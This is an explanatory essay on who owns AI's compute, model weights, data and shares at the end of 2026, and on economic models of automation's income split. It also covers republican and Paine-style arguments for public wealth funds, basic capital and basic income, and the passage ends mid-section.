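# Sharing the Ownership of AI: Compute, Model Weights, Data, Dividends and Basic Income

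## What is there to own in AI, and who owns it now?

Most adults live mainly on wages. A much smaller group draws a large income from assets such as shares, buildings and machines. If artificial intelligence (AI) does much of the work people are now paid to do, wages could shrink as a share of national income, and people without assets could come to depend on those who have them. Some proposals would spread the ownership of AI itself, so that more people receive its earnings directly. Others would leave ownership where it is and pay everyone a regular sum from those earnings. This section describes what there is to own in AI and who owns it at the end of 2026.

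### Compute, model weights and training data

An AI system such as Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, depends on three assets: compute, training data and model weights. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the processing capacity they supply. Training data is the text, images, code and other records a model learns from. During training, a program repeatedly shows the model pieces of this data and adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's predictions improve. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model.

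*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) counts compute as physical capital, alongside robots and factory equipment, because a chip can serve only a limited number of users at once. It treats AI software as a separate input because software costs almost nothing to copy, so its owners can scale it up to whatever hardware is available.

The law also treats the assets differently. Chips and buildings are ordinary property, which an owner can lease, mortgage or sell. Weights are harder to classify. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, argued that nobody can own machine learning as such, because it is a set of mathematical methods, but that a particular model is arguably its developer's property, which the developer can license on any terms. In practice, developers protect weights through secrecy and contracts with staff and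 customers. It is unsettled whether copyright also protects weights, since it traditionally covers what a human author creates and an automatic process sets the weights. Secrecy is a fragile basis for ownership because nobody can recall the copies once a file leaks or a company publishes it as open weights for anyone to download and run.

Training data has the patchiest legal protection. Copyright covers a novel or a photograph but not the facts in it, and courts are still deciding how far copyright restricts training. Privacy law gives people some say over records about themselves but rarely any claim to income from them. A website's terms of service can transfer users' rights to the site. Furendal recounted that the programmers' forum Stack Overflow sold AI developers access to answers its users had written, citing a clause that made those answers the company's property.

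### Where the money goes

An imaginary household in Ohio, made up of a bookkeeper, a delivery driver and their teenage daughter, has a mortgaged house, owns no shares and pays $20 a month for Claude. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Over the same six months it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models. If the household's $20 is divided in the same proportions, about $3 pays for answering customers' requests, about $12 for developing later models, and the other $5 for everything else, including sales, administration and any profit. These are company-wide averages, and the cost of serving one family could be well above or below them.

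Much of that $15 passes to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the data centres and lease out their capacity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud providers also resell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. Such sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026.

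Cloud providers design some chips and buy many more from Nvidia. For the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for the remaining $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents on each dollar of sales.

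Shareholders come last in the chain. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to them during the quarter. It paid part of this as dividends, which are payments to owners out of an asset's returns, and spent the rest buying back its own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on the business. Someone who held 100 Nvidia shares at the start of December is due a $25 dividend on December 23, while the Ohio household, whose subscription helped pay for the chips, is due nothing.

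Owning a share does not guarantee a regular income either. Mowshowitz (2026) told prospective buyers in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that there will be no dividends. Anthropic's shareholders therefore gain only if they can sell at a higher price, and a fund holding only Anthropic shares would have to sell some to pay anyone.

### Four rights of ownership

Ownership is a bundle of rights, and different people can hold different parts of it. If the Ohio family let their house, the tenants would use it, while the family would collect the rent, decide on alterations and keep the right to sell. The family's ownership would still be incomplete because, as Furendal noted of productive property in general, tax law gives the state a right to some of the profits and safety rules limit what owners may do.

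The four rights that matter most for AI are the rights to use an asset, take the income from it, control it and sell it. The table shows how they apply to a company that keeps its weights closed and leases its compute, as Anthropic largely does.

| Asset | Use | Income | Control | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI company, while its lease lasts | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, within the contract | Cloud provider |
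| Model weights | AI company; customers only through its service | AI company, less resellers' fees | AI company | AI company, mostly by licence |
| Training data | AI company, subject to copyright and privacy law | Publishers and websites that license collections | Divided among authors, websites and the people described | Rights holders, by licence |
| Company shares | None | Shareholders | Holders of voting shares | Shareholders, subject to any restrictions |

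A share in an AI company is a claim on all three assets: the hardware the company owns or leases, the weights, and its rights in data. The claim covers only what remains after the company has paid its bills, and it does not let the shareholder run a job on the company's chips or look at the weights.

### Who holds the rights at the end of 2026

Universities once built most of the notable AI models, but in 2023 companies released 108 large general-purpose models, against 28 from academia. Furendal attributed the shift to the rising cost of training, from roughly $900 for Google's Transformer model in 2017 to about $190 million for its Gemini Ultra in 2023. Both costs are rough estimates because developers keep the details secret, but training has clearly become more expensive. Investors who could supply that much capital ended up with the shares.

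Anthropic's flotation, its first sale of shares to the public, shows in unusual detail who owns one such company. The shares began trading on November 19, 2026 at an offer price of $83. At that price, according to Lichtenberg, Amazon's 14.6% of the company was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% about $147 billion. The seven founders together held 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), less than either of the two cloud companies.

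The founders nevertheless have far more power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several classes of share that separate income from control:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry a claim on the company's value and one vote each.
- Class N shares carry the same financial claim but ordinarily no vote. Amazon and Google hold this class.
- A single Class F share, held by a company that the founders organized, carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no financial claim at all.
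- Class T shares let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elect and remove a majority of the directors. They too carry no financial claim.

Employees other than the founders receive another class of shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A member of the public who buys a Class A share gets the right to sell it, a claim on future income and very little control. Giving these shares to every citizen would spread the company's wealth without giving the public much say in how it trains or deploys its models.

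Anthropic's suppliers are also among its owners. Alongside its flotation, a group including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Google now leases compute to Anthropic, resells its models, owns part of it and competes with it through its own Gemini models. Tracing AI income to its owners therefore repeatedly leads to the shareholders of a few very large listed companies.

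Some AI companies are harder for ordinary savers to invest in. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX, which has an AI division, listed its shares in June 2026, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will probably not do so until 2027. Until a company lists, its shares belong mostly to founders, employees and large investors. This is part of a longer trend in the United States. Trammell estimates in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation, that privately held firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

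Anyone with savings can buy listed shares, but ownership is very uneven. According to Trammell, the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares in 2023, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. If a town of 100 households owned shares in these proportions and the shares paid out $100 in total, the richest household would receive $54, the next nine about $4.33 each, the next forty 15 cents each, and the remaining fifty 2 cents each.

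Economists summarize such patterns with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. To calculate it, they rank people from the smallest holding to the largest and plot the share of the total owned by the bottom 1%, the bottom 2% and so on. If everyone owned the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between that diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. In the town just described, the bottom 50% own 1% of the shares, the bottom 90% own 7% and the bottom 99% own 46%. Joining those points with straight lines leaves an area of about 0.05 under the curve, compared with 0.5 under the diagonal, so the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.05) / 0.5, or 0.9. Holdings are also unequal within each group, especially within the top 1%, so Trammell puts the true figure for share ownership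 well over 0.9.

The same essay gives a coefficient of 0.75 for all American wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution. The wealth figure is the least certain of these, because Trammell first cited 0.83 from a report by the bank UBS, then replaced it after the report went offline. By either figure, wealth is much more concentrated than income, and shares are more concentrated still. The Stone Center (2025) reported that income from capital is also much more concentrated than income from labour across high-income capitalist economies.

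About 42% of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022, and the Ohio household is among them. Like many families of modest means, it owns part of a house, but that gives it no claim on the earnings of a data centre. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population.

### The main proposals

The plans for changing this pattern go by similar names and would give the household quite different things. The sums below are only illustrations.

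**Basic income** is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no work requirement or means test. If the government paid $500 a month per person, the household would receive $1,500 a month whether or not the bookkeeper kept her job, but it would own no more of AI than before. No country has adopted such a scheme permanently, according to Growiec and colleagues.

**A public wealth fund**, also called a sovereign wealth fund, owns assets on the public's behalf. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, suggest an AI fund modelled on Norway's oil fund or Singapore's Temasek. Such a fund could spend its returns on public services or pay a social dividend, an equal sum to every resident or citizen. A dividend of $1,000 a year each would give the household $3,000. The fund's managers would vote the shares, and the household could not sell its part of the fund.

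**Universal basic capital** means giving every person income-earning assets, such as shares, in their own name. The household might have three accounts, each holding $10,000 of shares. Together they would yield $900 a year if dividends were 3%, and their value would rise and fall with the market. Designers disagree about whether people should be allowed to sell. Growiec and colleagues argue that holdings should not be transferable, because otherwise the assets could end up concentrated again.

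**Universal basic compute** means giving every person a claim on computing capacity that they can use, sell or give away. Huang and Manning describe a version in which governments treat compute as a public utility, with a basic allocation for each citizen. The bookkeeper might use her allocation to run an AI agent that prepares accounts for her own clients, while the driver might sell his. Neither would own the data centre or have a vote on how its operator runs it.

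## If AI did most of the work, which owners would receive the income?

Chips, model weights and workers' skills all contribute to what an AI economy produces, but the owners of one of them could take nearly all the income. Growiec and colleagues conclude that after full automation, when AI and machines can do every economically essential task without people, nearly all income would go to the owners of hardware, which includes compute, robots and other physical capital. Workers would receive almost nothing, and eventually the owners of AI software would too. If that is right, a stake in model weights would be a poor long-run investment for the public. But the reasoning has a gap, and what software owners could charge depends largely on competition.

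### How the model works

In the model, production requires physical capital and cognitive work. Physical capital includes vans that move parcels, ovens that bake bread and chips that perform calculations. Cognitive work supplies the instructions and can come from people or AI software. Neither is much use without the other, so a delivery firm that buys a second van delivers no more parcels if it has no person or software to drive it.

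Growiec and colleagues express this with a standard formula in economics:

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

Y is output, K is physical capital and S is the total cognitive input. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The exponent θ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The authors make it negative, so extra capital soon adds very little without extra cognitive work, and vice versa. A second formula of the same type combines human cognitive work and AI into S. Its exponent, ω, changes as AI becomes more capable.

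If AI remains a tool, ω is negative, and the work requires both people and software. The Ohio bookkeeper might let AI draft accounts but have to check every one. Drafting gets cheaper each year but checking does not, so output depends increasingly on how much people can check. Software's share of income rises at first, then falls towards zero, and labour and hardware again divide income in stable proportions.

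Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone, while others still require a person. The bookkeeper might hand invoices and payroll to AI and spend all day settling disputes with clients. Output grows much more than when AI is only a tool, and software owners may earn high incomes for longer. Eventually the human tasks hold back the rest of the economy. The people who do them are scarce and well paid, and software's share of income again falls towards zero.

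With full automation, ω is positive and AI can replace people in every essential task. Software can spread to any suitable hardware, so cognitive work becomes abundant and hardware becomes scarce. Labour's and software's shares of income fall towards zero, and hardware's share approaches 100%.

### A worked example

With θ = −1 and α = 1/2, output is 2KS / (K + S), where K is hardware and S is cognitive input, and hardware's share of income is S / (K + S). When both inputs equal 1, hardware's share is 50%. If AI raises cognitive input to 10 while hardware stays at 1, hardware's share rises to 10/11, or about 91%. At a cognitive input of 100, it is 100/101, or about 99%.

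Output rises from 1 to about 1.8 and then to 1.98. No amount of cognitive work could raise it to 2, because there is a limited amount of hardware to direct. Total payment for cognitive work falls from 0.5 to 0.02, even though the amount of that work increases a hundredfold.

The table below splits cognitive input between people, whose input is fixed at 1, and AI that can replace them one for one. Each input is assumed to earn what it adds to output.

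| Hardware | People | AI | Output | Hardware's share | AI software's share | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.82 | 90.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% |

While hardware stays at 1, software's share peaks at about 17% and then shrinks. Growiec and colleagues expect a temporary surge like this. Its size would depend on how much of the existing machinery built for human operators could also be run by AI.

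### Would hardware stay scarce?

In the last row of the table, hardware and cognitive input both rise a hundredfold, and hardware's share is still 50%. Under the paper's formula, that share can approach 100%, as the paper concludes, only if cognitive input keeps outgrowing hardware without limit. But the paper also assumes that hardware, cognitive input and output all grow at the same rate in the long run, so its assumption and its conclusion cannot both hold.

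With equal growth, labour's share would still fall, to 0.5% in the last row, but AI software would be about as valuable to own as hardware.

One way out is to drop the assumption. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper by Growiec and Prettner on growth and catastrophic risk, the quantity of digital software equals the level of technology times the efficiency of algorithms times the amount of compute. Doubling the compute doubles the software, and better algorithms raise it further, so cognitive input outgrows hardware as long as technology and algorithms keep improving. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) offer some historical support in *Hardware and software*, where they found that software, including human skills, grew systematically faster than hardware in the United States between 1968 and 2019.

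Hardware's share could reach 100% in the limit only if that improvement never stopped. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, includes ceilings on progress because there are known limits to how far algorithms can improve. If progress stopped when cognitive input was ten times hardware, hardware's share in the example would settle at 91%. A ceiling therefore weakens the conclusion but may not overturn it. That depends largely on how much software outgrows hardware before progress stops, which is unknown.

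Hardware owners could also end up with nearly all the income because software is so easy to copy. If each new unit of hardware comes with all the AI it can run, free of charge, then doubling the hardware doubles both cognitive input and output, and the hardware's owners can keep the proceeds. Software owners receive the 49.5% in the last row only if they can stop others from running the weights without paying. The split between compute and weights therefore depends heavily on market power, which Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave unspecified.

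### What could software owners charge?

Economists call income rent when it exceeds what it takes to bring an asset or service into use, often because of scarcity or market power. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) argues that the lasting rent from automation would go to the owners of AI's intellectual property, which is nearly the reverse of what Growiec and colleagues conclude. Anyone with enough money can build more robots, so competition pushes the return on robots down to an ordinary level, whereas a leading AI model is much harder to reproduce.

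In Wossnig's main simulations, the AI rent is about an eighth of output. It rises to about a quarter if developers gain pricing power and AI takes over whole jobs, and it approaches half in an extreme case. Wossnig assumed the one-eighth figure, so the simulations illustrate what market power could be worth but provide little evidence of how much of it developers will have.

Open weights would limit how much the developer of a leading model could charge. Suppose a person charges $50 to prepare a set of accounts and AI can do the job with $2 of compute. A developer with the only capable model could charge almost $50. If someone publishes the weights of an equally good model, any firm can hire compute and offer the same service, so the price falls to about $2 and the developer earns nothing from its weights. If the open model makes mistakes that cost $5 to fix, the closed developer can charge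 about $7 and earn about $5 in rent, compared with almost $48 as a monopolist.

Prices have fallen quickly. Wossnig cites an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of taxes on AI usage, that the price per token (the fragment of text by which developers usually bill) has been falling by a factor of roughly 200 a year. Even if the true rate is a fraction of that, developers cannot rely on income from an old model for long. To stay ahead, they must pay for research compute, on which Anthropic already spends far more than on serving customers, so some of the rent on weights passes to hardware owners. Customers also gain from cheaper AI, but that gain does not count as anyone's capital income.

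Hardware companies also have market power. AI demand has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Profit makes up more than half of Nvidia's revenue. Much of that profit comes from chip designs, which are intellectual property, as model weights arguably are, while other companies own the factories that make the chips. Income from hardware and income from ideas are therefore harder to separate in practice than in the model.

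High prices also encourage construction. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centre projects will take about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. The new supply could reduce hardware rents, and the equipment will need replacing. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the equipment became obsolete after five years, the owner would have to set aside about $5.5 billion a year to replace it. Hardware's share in the model includes this replacement money, so even a fund that owned all the hardware could not pay out 99% of output.

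A fund with shares in chip makers, cloud companies and model developers would not have to predict which of them will earn the most, as a fund with only model weights or only data centres would. Growiec and colleagues' preference for taxing hardware over AI usage also depends on a prediction, that hardware owners will earn the most.

### Why inequality could keep growing

The split between chips and weights matters less to the Ohio household, which owns neither. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would remove a check on inequality. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

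Trammell and Patel reply that capital accumulation has limited itself in the past. When owners add machines faster than the workforce grows, each machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, so part of the benefit goes to wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also note that capital's share of income in the developed world has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

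Once robots and AI can operate the machines, adding more machines no longer raises wages. Capital's share of income would rise to 100%, and income would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. If all Americans held the same mixture of assets in different amounts, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to around 0.75, the current figure for wealth. But houses make up much of poorer families' wealth and would contribute little to an automated economy. Shares, whose ownership is far more concentrated, would probably earn more. Trammell and Patel therefore give 0.95 as an example of where the coefficient for income could settle. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

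Inequality would stop there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Suppose one family has $1 million that grows by 8% a year after the family's spending, and another has $100,000 that grows by 5%. After 50 years the richer family has about 41 times as much as the other, up from ten times. Today a child of the poorer family might close some of the gap by earning a good salary or founding a company. After full automation there would be no salaries to save from, and AI systems would do the work of entrepreneurs.

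Trammell and Patel expect small investors to earn lower returns than wealthy ones because small investors can rarely buy into fast-growing private companies. They acknowledge that AI could narrow this gap by making it easier to value such companies or to pool small savings. The prediction that inequality will keep growing is therefore less certain than the prediction that income will become as concentrated as capital.

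The latter prediction depends on full automation, and the historical studies cannot confirm it because they describe an economy in which machines still needed people. Its support is mainly theoretical. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, capital's share converges to 100% whether the tasks in the economy complement one another or can replace one another. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complained that Trammell and Patel's essay is hard to follow because it involves several issues at once, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Separating these issues is useful because a society could automate all its work and still have only modest capital income to distribute if it had to replace its machines every few years.

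### Why wages could stay high

Workers might keep a large share of income if people remained necessary for something that others strongly wanted. Suppose a household buys one meal and one hour of nursing a day, and each takes an hour of labour at $20. Nursing labour is then half of the household's spending. If automation cuts the cost of the meal to $1 and the household still buys one of each, nursing is $20 of the $21 it spends, or 95%. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why services such as live music become relatively expensive as manufacturing improves.

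Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could rise in these circumstances, but they doubt the circumstances would last, because someone will eventually build a machine that does the nursing. The disagreement is therefore about which tasks AI and robots will be unable to do, or customers will insist on having a person do, and how much people will spend on those tasks.

Physical work could preserve wages for a long time. Growiec and colleagues' formula for the economy includes human thinking but not human muscle, so it covers a bookkeeper's work but omits much of a delivery driver's. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) includes both. Moravec's paradox is the observation in robotics that skills easy for people, such as picking up a parcel, can be very hard for machines. In the paper's example, AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about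 92. Labour's share of income stays near one half for most of the period between, then falls to zero by year 100. The dates depend on invented inputs, but they show how the driver could keep earning decades after the bookkeeper's profession had disappeared.

A falling labour share does not always mean falling pay. In the last row of the table, the worker still receives 0.5 units, as before AI, while total output has risen a hundredfold. But someone competing directly with AI has little bargaining power. Growiec and colleagues point out that where AI can do a whole job, the wage will equal the cost of having AI do it. If an accountant used to charge $50 for work that AI can do for $2 of compute, the accountant's fee would fall to $2, which is too little to live on.

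*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes four less extreme scenarios for the United States over 30 years. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which leaves the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. Workers and owners share the extra income in proportion to what they would have earned anyway. In the harshest, productivity growth rises by a full percentage point, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population.

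Dynan and colleagues did not attach probabilities to the scenarios, and most people still have work in even the harshest one. They also mentioned, but did not model, the possibility that AI could raise the productivity of less-educated workers most and so narrow pay gaps.

### Jobs at the end of 2026

The clearest sign of trouble is weak white-collar hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a finding by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from hires that employers never made, so it doesn't appear in layoff figures.

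This trend is roughly what we would expect if AI were automating cognitive work before physical work, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause. By April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only five months, and few employers could have replaced many staff with AI. The institute's report lists AI only as a possible cause.

The unemployment rate may also hide some of AI's effects, because building AI creates work even if using it destroys some. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices have together raised US output by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Both effects come from extra spending, and Furman warns that much of the growth could vanish if share prices fell. He sees signs that AI is also making workers more productive, but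 calls them "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, likewise found small and mixed effects on the labour market and small effects on productivity. They noted that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. This slow adoption could explain the small effects even if AI eventually replaces many workers. They also did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

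None of these studies measures how AI has changed the division of income between workers, software owners and hardware owners. Job counts are not enough to work this out, because the wages of people still in work could rise or fall at the same time. Even a clear rise in software's share would not show whether AI will remain a tool or go on to replace everyone, because in Growiec and colleagues' model the share can rise at first in either case. A better indicator would be the pay of people who move into the tasks AI cannot yet do. It should keep rising under partial automation, but under full automation it would eventually fall as AI learned to do those tasks too.

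## Does having no property make a person unfree?

If AI takes over the work of the bookkeeper in the Ohio household, a large enough payment could replace her lost wages. Some philosophers think people who own no productive assets have a further problem, even when wages are good, because their living depends on what owners decide. These philosophers call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic rather than the American party. They hold that people are free only if nobody dominates them. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will, even without using it.

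### The argument

The republican case can be set out in four steps:

1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it does so.
2. The propertyless need the permission or payments of owners to make a living.
3. Owners may refuse, or set terms, at will.
4. Owners therefore dominate the propertyless, even if the owners are kind.

An agent here can be a person, a company or a state.

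The first premise goes back to Rome, where republicans regarded a slave with a kind master as no less a slave. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) contrasts it with the more familiar view that freedom is the absence of interference. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that view, compared the options in a choice to doors and argued that a person is free if all the doors are open, including those the person does not want to go through. Pettit objects that the person is still not free if a doorkeeper could shut any of them.

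Suppose the delivery driver works for a parcel firm whose owner may dismiss staff for any reason. He spends his Saturdays campaigning for a candidate the owner detests, but the owner is easy-going and lets him. If freedom is non-interference, the driver is as free as someone with a secure contract, because nobody stops or punishes either of them. If freedom is non-domination, he is less free, because he can campaign only as long as the owner tolerates it. If a less tolerant owner takes over, the driver may have to stop, even though neither his contract nor the law has changed. On this second view, a law against political dismissals would have made him freer from the start, even if it never changed how the first owner treated him.

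The example is realistic. In *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work*, O'Shea quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's finding that only about half of American workers have even partial protection for what they say off duty.

A defender of freedom as non-interference could reply that a likely dismissal already reduces the driver's freedom and that a very unlikely one hardly matters. Kandiyali (2022), in *Should socialists be republicans?*, accepts that such adjustments cover many cases but thinks the republican account describes an employer's power more naturally.

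Domination also comes in degrees. In Pettit's account, it depends partly on how difficult or dangerous interference would be for the powerful person. An owner who would face a lawsuit for dismissing the driver dominates him less than one who would face no consequences. Pettit's test for whether people have enough protection is whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test does not require equal wealth, since people could pass it even if others were rich enough to own private planes, but Pettit expects that a society would need a good deal of redistribution for everyone to pass.

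### Is refusing someone a job interference?

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that owners interfere with people when they refuse them work or payment. This is not obvious, because Pettit himself says that offering someone a reward they can reject only adds to their options. By that reasoning, a job offer makes the driver freer, and a firm that declines to make one leaves his freedom unchanged.

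The best reply is that people who go ahead without permission are stopped. Neves and Merrill, in an essay on basic income and freedom, recount an example from the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Jeremy Waldron. If someone without the fare tries to travel from London to Edinburgh, the train company will keep them off the train or make them get off. Their lack of money exposes them to interference. In the same way, the police would stop the driver if he loaded an idle van and started his own delivery round without the owner's permission.

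Libertarians can answer this with Robert Nozick's argument that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. If the van rightfully belongs to the firm, keeping the driver out of it doesn't take away any freedom he was entitled to. Pettit rules this answer out by assuming that a hindrance reduces freedom even when it is morally justified. Ordinary usage supports him, since we normally say that a prisoner has lost his freedom even if he deserved his sentence.

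But the assumption that rightful enforcement can reduce freedom also counts against redistribution, because taxing owners to pay the propertyless then reduces the owners' freedom. O'Shea quotes the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, which counts taxes and regulation as losses of economic freedom for this reason. Any set of property rules restricts somebody, so defenders of redistribution have to show why the restrictions on the propertyless are worse. Republican theorists answer that an owner can use his power as he pleases, whereas a tax set by law and open to challenge need not be arbitrary. Another answer is that what owners hold was never entirely theirs.

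### What owners might owe

In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, the revolutionary writer Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Farming made land about ten times as valuable, and the farmers had a right to the value they added. But because nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, they ended up owning both, and more than half the population lost its inheritance. He concluded that landowners owed everyone else a ground-rent.

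Paine estimated England's total capital at £1.3 billion and assumed that all of it was passed on through deaths every 30 years, or about £43.3 million a year. He proposed to take a tenth of every estate and, on average, another tenth of those that went to distant relatives or strangers, which would raise about £5.7 million. That would pay £10 a year to each of 400,000 people over 50, and £15 to each of the 90,000 people he expected to claim it on turning 21. About £317,000 would be left for younger people who were blind or disabled.

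Paine meant the £15 as a start in life. He thought a young couple with £30 between them could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres. Rich and poor would both be entitled to the money because it was compensation and not charity.

The part of this argument about land applies to only a small part of AI. Data centres occupy land and chips contain minerals, but people made the chips and the model weights. Paine had a second argument, which covers things people make. He argued that nobody could grow rich alone on an island, so anyone who accumulates more than their own hands produce owes part of it back to society. This applies to AI companies, but it doesn't determine how much they owe. Paine's figure of a tenth doesn't settle that either, because it was his guess at the natural share of existing wealth.

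Paine's argument also requires a different remedy from the republican one. Once the heirs had paid, he had no further complaint against them, even if the young couple still had to work for a landlord who could dismiss them at will.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs took the idea of a common inheritance much further. In *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) argue that most income in rich countries consists of gifts and rents. People today gain very unequal benefits, through their economic activities, from technology that earlier generations developed. Since people today did not create these benefits, Van Parijs and Vanderborght conclude that society should share them fairly by giving everyone the highest basic income the economy can sustain. They say explicitly that their case does not depend on robots taking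 people's jobs.

Van Parijs defends basic income as a way to give people what he calls real freedom. According to *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a review of his work, this includes the freedom to choose among "the various lives one might wish to lead", and so between work and leisure. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he pointed out that a higher basic income makes it easier to work part-time, become self-employed or accept lower pay for a job one likes.

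The usual objection is that people who can work should not live off those who do. The American philosopher John Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reply that factory workers would still have higher incomes than surfers. They think benefits should match contributions within a joint project, such as cooking a family meal, but not when a society divides what everyone has inherited. They admit this distinction needs refining, because producing goods for a market is arguably a joint project too. Full automation would weaken the objection, since no one would be working to feed the surfer, though owners could still object to paying the tax.

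The payment that gives people the most real freedom may not be the one that best protects them from domination. *Basic Income* (2022), an encyclopedia article, notes that the highest sustainable payment could be less than people need to live on. It would still widen their choices, but they would have to take whatever work they could get. A very generous payment would give people a great deal of real freedom, but if an official could cancel it at any time, a republican would still regard them as dominated.

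### Does competition among employers remove the power?

The argument has a gap between its second and third premises. The driver needs a job from some owner, and any owner may refuse him one, but this doesn't mean he needs a job from one particular owner. If twenty parcel firms are looking for drivers, no single firm can keep him out of work by dismissing him.

Drugge (2025) argues in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (*Basic Income Studies*) that dependence is objectionable only if it puts people at the mercy of particular people or organizations. Having to sell one's labour need not do that in a truly competitive labour market, but it can if there are only a few employers. Kandiyali adds that competition restricts what employers can do, because a firm that keeps making decisions on a whim is likely to go out of business.

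Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, tells a parable against this view. A student driving home to Nevada stops at a small casino. The games favour the house, but nobody has to play, so the student has no complaint. Twenty years later, casinos own the entire state. The student can choose which one to work for, and each owner truthfully says he isn't forcing anyone to stay, but there is no longer anywhere to go that the casinos don't own.

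Widerquist concludes that people who must work for someone else to meet their basic needs are in effect forced labourers, however many employers they can choose from. To be free, they need "the power to say no" to every employer. People once had this power if they could farm unclaimed land, and in an industrial society a basic income could provide it. The payment would have to cover basic needs, because otherwise people would still have to work for someone else.

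Competition protects the driver from a firm whose demands are worse than usual, but not from demands that all firms make. If every parcel company films its drivers, he will be filmed whichever one he works for. Whether this counts as domination depends on whether owners who never coordinate can dominate anyone as a group.

### Can a structure dominate, or only an agent?

Most republicans say that only agents can dominate, because domination is subjection to someone's will and a market or a property system has no will. Pettit thinks poverty and weak bargaining power matter because they more or less guarantee that some agent will be able to dominate the people affected.

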